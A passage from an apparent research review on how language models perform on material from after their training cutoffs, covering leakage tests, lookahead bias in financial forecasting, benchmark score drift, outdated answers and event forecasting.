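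Low recall of events after the cutoff doesn't rule out leaked text, because a model that knows very little would also score low. TimeCapsuleLLM could not correctly date and explain any event from before or after its cutoff. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff, so it would probably also fail to recall most later events that had leaked into its training data. It recalled one of 1,168 later events (0.1%). If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, that one success would suggest that about sixteen had leaked.

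Results also vary between runs. In an earlier run of the same test, Talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, although its strict score in the table is zero. Conversation training raised its strict recall of old events twelvefold, so a test of the version without it would miss most of what the model can recall, and perhaps most of its leaks.

The relaxed standard can make the opposite error by counting the foresight that researchers hope to find as leakage. A description already reveals that something happened, and a well-informed model from 1913 might correctly predict who took part or what followed. A correct year is stronger evidence of a leak. TypewriterLM generated the claim that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919 at a conference in Washington, and Luo and colleagues count this as leakage even though they have not found the source.

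### Lookahead bias in financial forecasts

Economists face the same problem when they test language models on past share prices. A model trained on text up to 2024, given a company's news from 2015 and asked whether the company's shares will rise, may reproduce the answer from its training text instead of predicting it. Economists call this lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys two remedies.

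One remedy is entity neutering, in which a language model repeatedly removes identifying information from a news report so that the forecasting model cannot recognize the case. If the forecasting model is less accurate on the anonymous version, it may have been relying on its memory of what happened. However, the drop could also come from losing information about the company's size and business, which a forecaster working in 2015 would have known from its name.

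The other remedy is to train a separate model for each period on text available before it. Kocur describes TiMaGPT as twelve small models trained on news and old versions of Wikipedia, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. DatedGPT, which Luo and colleagues group with this work, also has yearly cutoffs.

Researchers can use such a series to test whether apparent foresight is really memory, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a modern model correctly predicts the direction of share prices in 60% of cases from 2015, and a model with a cutoff at the end of 2014 is correct in 53%. The modern model might have memorized the outcomes, or it might just be better at interpreting financial news. Researchers can then compare it with a new dated model on cases from after both cutoffs. If its lead shrinks from seven percentage points to one, memory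 probably accounted for about six points of the original lead.

This comparison works best when the dated models are nearly as capable as the modern one. Earlier dated models were much less capable, but Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap substantially in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* by training models with up to four billion parameters on a trillion tokens of date-filtered text. Such a series could also provide a comparable model for every year, which most studies of temporal generalization lack. Each model could serve as a persistence baseline for later text and as a reference for models with earlier cutoffs.

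Researchers who have only a modern model can test it by changing the date in the prompt. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) examines whether a language model's accuracy on past periods is a reason to trust its economic forecasts. Suppose a prompt contains ten years of growth figures ending in 2007, and a second version labels the same figures as ending in 1997. A model that forecasts only from the figures should give nearly the same answer to both. If a model predicts a deep recession only when the label is 2007, its forecast probably draws on training data about the financial crisis. A small change in the answer would be weak evidence of this, since Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day can change a model's output.

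## Released models tested on material from after their cutoff

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers chose the training text themselves. The models that companies release are usually larger, and the companies often reveal little about the training data. Many companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so researchers mostly test these models with questions about recent material. Scores sometimes fall on material from after the cutoff, but they can also stay level or rise.

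### Scores that change from year to year

Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, without web access. In one test, the models answered short questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. In another, they read a paragraph from a scientific paper with blanks in place of its references and had to match each blank with a paper from a list. These papers date from 2012 to 2025. Both models did better on later news and worse on later papers.

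Neither trend directly measures temporal generalization. GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so even the latest news questions almost certainly concern events from well before its training cutoff. It may do better on later questions only because the web has more text about 2020 than about 2007. Most of the scientific papers probably predate the cutoff too. The candidates for each blank are all the papers cited in the source paper, so if later papers cite more work, their blanks have more wrong options. Thomas and colleagues did not test these explanations.

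They found another such trend when two of Google's Gemma 3 models judged whether Reddit posts with pictures were true or fake. Accuracy rose substantially between posts from 2012 and posts from 2019. The cutoff cannot have caused this rise, because all of the posts predate the models' cutoff of August 2024. Someone comparing average scores before and after a cutoff could easily mistake such a trend for an effect of the cutoff.

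LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming problems, so it can test models on problems released after their cutoff. Thomas and colleagues used its results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. They compared two ways to predict a model's score for the next month: persistence, which repeats the latest month's score, and the average of all earlier months. Persistence had 45% less error, and 39% less when they used only months after each model's cutoff. Scores therefore continue to drift even when leaked problems can't be the reason. The drift may come from changes in the difficulty of the problems.

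Extending a straight line through the past scores did no better on these problems than persistence, which assumes no change. On yearly scores from 12 other tests, the straight line did clearly worse, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points compared with 2.0 for persistence.

### Reasoning questions and verbatim text

When accuracy drops after the cutoff, researchers often suspect that older questions leaked into the training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that the drop depends heavily on how the questions are made. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 questions from theorems in these papers. Each question has one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach.

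Eight models from four developers answered the questions. Their accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. Zhang and colleagues then took abstracts from 400 of the papers, blanked out five important terms in each, and had three of the models fill them in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For composed questions, it covers only physics.

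| Model | Composed questions, before cutoff | After cutoff | Blanks in abstracts, before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 32.7 |

The drops on the blanks are small, and the one for o4-mini could easily be chance. Three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

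The two kinds of question require different knowledge. One composed question asks how far along a bounded, steadily rising or falling sequence one must go to find a stretch where it barely changes. The question contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a model that has learned the methods can solve it even if the theorem was published after the model's cutoff. The other kind asks for a word missing from an abstract, as in "local stability for [blank] processes". Several words would fit, but only the original word counts as correct, and a model has to guess it unless it remembers it from training on the abstract.

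Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in OLMo2, whose training data are public. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's prediction would change if a given training document had counted slightly more during training. They chose 40 papers from the training data and ranked them among 10,000 documents by their influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. This fits the explanation, although a fill-in question also repeats most of the abstract, and that overlap alone may raise the paper's rank.

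Rewording can also remove the drop. When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs still solved them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline after their cutoffs. Rewording removed only part of the drop on multiple-choice questions about events in the news, since it can't supply the outcome of an event that a model has never read about. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.6 points after its cutoff on the original questions and 5.0 on the reworded ones.

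Losses on later text vary by source for similar reasons. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that open models' loss per character tended to rise on later BBC news but stayed almost flat on newly written Wikipedia text. When they had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples from each source, it labelled about 98% of the Wikipedia samples as being about historical subjects and 92% of the BBC samples as being about recent ones. On arXiv papers, the loss fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to researchers writing more like ChatGPT, which can make later text easier to predict even if no model anticipated the change.

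A steady score on later reasoning questions is therefore not evidence of extrapolation. It does suggest that a model asked to write a mathematics paper from 2031 could fill it with correct results, but these tests do not measure whether mathematicians in 2031 would be working on those results.

### Which past a model reproduces

A model that only reproduces its training data does not necessarily reproduce the latest part of it. Cheng and colleagues' method uses perplexity to find the month of Wikipedia that a model predicts best. That month differed from the model's training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models without instruction training. Van Adrichem and colleagues calculated this average from eight models in the original study and five in their own replication. The table gives examples.

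| Model | End of training data | Best-predicted month of Wikipedia | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

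The average combines five older models, all trained on the Pile, that missed by only six months with eight models with data from 2023 that missed by about four years. The test articles end in April 2023, so a model with data up to December 2023 had to miss by at least eight months. This explains only a small part of the gap.

Old copies of a page can outnumber recent ones in web crawls. Suppose that every year some website copies the current version of a Wikipedia article and never updates the copy, and that a developer combines the crawls from 2019 to 2023. The 2019 copy appears in all five crawls, the 2020 copy in four, and so on down to the 2023 copy, which appears in one. Of the 15 copies in the collection, five are from 2019 and only one is from 2023.

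Software that removes duplicates often fails to correct this. Two copies of an article may differ in a few sentences or in the surrounding text, so a program that looks for exact matches keeps both. Versions of an article can also give the same information in different words.

Cheng and colleagues checked this explanation by searching nearly four trillion tokens of training data for text resembling their test articles and assigning each match to the closest monthly version. The months with the most matches were generally the ones the models predicted best. Falcon's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, yet a model trained only on these data still predicted the Wikipedia of about January 2020 best, because other sites had copied so much of it. Model size made little difference. Versions of LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion parameters all had their lowest perplexity on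 articles from the same month.

By contrast, for models whose training data end in early 2020, perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise at that point. A news article usually has only one version, so the training data do not mix older versions with newer ones. The test articles end in July 2020, so the test does not show whether the same is true of newer models.

Models can also be less accurate about events in the years just before their stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who died on a certain day, and scores each answer from 0 to 2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 correctly marks the end of the data, but the model's scores were already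 lower for the two years before it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions from forecasting websites. Most of the 30 models they examined were more accurate on events from five to seven years before their release than on events from the 20 months before it.

### Outdated, invented and missing answers

A persistence forecast for an office is the name of whoever held it at the cutoff. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected data that show how often models give this answer. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, using Wikidata records of who held each position and when. Six open models with two to nine billion parameters answered them. The table shows counts of the wrong answers to questions where the correct holder took over after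 the model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | No recorded holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
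| Gemma 2, 2 billion | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

Across the six models, only 13% of these answers named the holder at the cutoff. Another 15% named someone who had already left by then, and 72% matched nobody in the records. Models of this size therefore often fail to make even a persistence forecast. Some of the unmatched names may be correct, because the records are incomplete and the matching program can miss unusual spellings.

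Most of the invented names probably have little to do with the passage of time. Even when the position had not changed hands since the cutoff, about 73% of answers fell into a similar category, mostly of unrecorded names. Many of the positions are obscure, such as coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, and small models may never have learned who held them. Larger models would presumably invent fewer names and give more outdated ones.

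The models often gave outdated answers with confidence. Among answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. But Elbadry and colleagues found that the models' internal values contain information about change that their answers do not reflect. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these values as input, to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. On facts it had not trained on, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 across models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measures based on the model's confidence, or on whether its answer was likely to be true, averaged at most 0.56.

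The probe may detect more than which positions change hands often. A formula using only each position's past rate of change and the time since the cutoff scored 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. For positions with no recorded change before the cutoff, the formula was no better than chance, but the probe still scored 0.78. The models may therefore have learned something about which facts will soon change, for example from reports of a planned retirement. However, the probe needed examples of facts that had changed after the cutoff, so the models could not have made this forecast by themselves.

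Models trained to follow instructions can also decline to answer. *LLMLagBench* instructed models to write "I don't know" if they did not know. On questions about the period after each model's last sharp fall in knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, xAI's Grok-4 declined 77%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. Gemma 3 declined 46% with 27 billion parameters and 13% with 4 billion. These refusals are honest, but they don't show what the model would have considered likely.

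### Real papers that look invented

Models also have trouble recognizing real material from after their cutoff. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as citation checkers, which look for references that a language model has made up. The models received the details of one reference at a time and had to decide, without searching, whether it was real. The main tests used papers from 2021 to 2023. An additional set had 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 false references.

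Eight models wrongly called between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer real papers fake. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rejected 75.9% of the newer papers, compared with 41.1% of the real papers in the main set. For models with earlier cutoffs, F1 fell to about 0.55. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing fakes and calling real papers fake. A program that called every reference in the new set fake would score 0.50.

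Two Anthropic models with later cutoffs were hardly affected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12.0% of the newer papers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.3%, both within a percentage point of their rates on older papers. The models may have been better at allowing for papers they did not know, or they may have trained on the newer papers. To find out, Kim and colleagues checked whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title. The results for Opus 4.7 favoured the first explanation, but the researchers consider this evidence preliminary.

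Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of false rejections by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Reminding models of their cutoff in the prompt reduced false rejections, but mostly because the models declined to decide.

Hubinger and colleagues saw similar behaviour when a model judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic because of their later dates. In both cases, the model treated unfamiliar material as false, although most real papers from after its cutoff should be unfamiliar to it. If a study uses a language model to judge whether documents dated 2031 are plausible, the model could give higher ratings to those that resemble the past, even if a model with good foresight wrote the others.

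### The papers that models find most surprising

Some later papers are much harder to predict than others. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open models to measure the perplexity of more than two million abstracts published after the models' cutoffs. The models are small by current standards, but they gave high perplexity to mostly the same abstracts. The table gives average perplexities for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

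| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Papers connected with *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

The celebrated papers and the retracted ones were both harder to predict than the average article. In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Award-winning conference papers also had higher perplexity than other papers at the same conferences. In the arts and humanities, however, papers with the lowest perplexity were more common in prestigious journals.

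It is too early to know whether these papers will have a transformative long-term influence, since most came out after March 2023. In leading journals, the surprising papers received fewer early citations than others. Zhang and Evans also did not compare the models with one trained on text from the same months. Papers that combine several fields use unusual mixtures of terms, which could raise any model's perplexity, however recent its training data. To rule out simple differences in phrasing, Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, which changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation.

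If the pattern is right, a model's predictions fit routine future science best and the most celebrated and most dubious papers worst. A model could still write many unusual abstracts despite their high perplexity, but it has little information about which unusual claims will turn out to be true. Programs that favour likely tokens also tend to remove unusual claims first. Papers generated for 2031 would then contain fewer breakthroughs and fewer failures than real science.

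### Forecasting events

Forecasting questions test what a model expects to happen without requiring it to write about the events. In FreshBench, a test by Zhu and colleagues, a model chooses among answers to questions such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on 7 June 2024. GPT-4o answered 62% of questions correctly when the outcome was known before its release, and 39% in July and August 2024, after its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 23% over the same period. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 50% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

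The earlier figures measure memory as well as forecasting ability, because the training data may contain the outcomes. Zhu and colleagues used the release date as the cutoff to ensure that later questions were new. But *LLMLagBench* places the end of one GPT-4o version's knowledge in October 2023, ten months before that version's release, so some of the questions from before the release probably also required forecasting. The questions also differ from month to month, and those from some months may have been harder.

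Letting a model search the news changes what such a test measures. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding news articles to the input made forecasts significantly more accurate. A model that searches on 1 June for a forecast about 7 June has to predict only a week ahead, even if its training ended a year earlier. Without search, it would have to predict across the whole period since its cutoff. Success with search shows that the model can use recent information, which is useful in practice but is weak evidence of whether it can extrapolate from its training data.

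A model with excellent probabilities would still have to turn them into a document. Suppose it correctly gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance of going the expected way. The chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A newspaper page that reports all ten going as expected would therefore probably be wrong, and a typical page should contain about two surprises. The model has to choose those surprises and write the rest of the page to fit them, including causes, reactions and consequences that the forecasting questions didn't cover.
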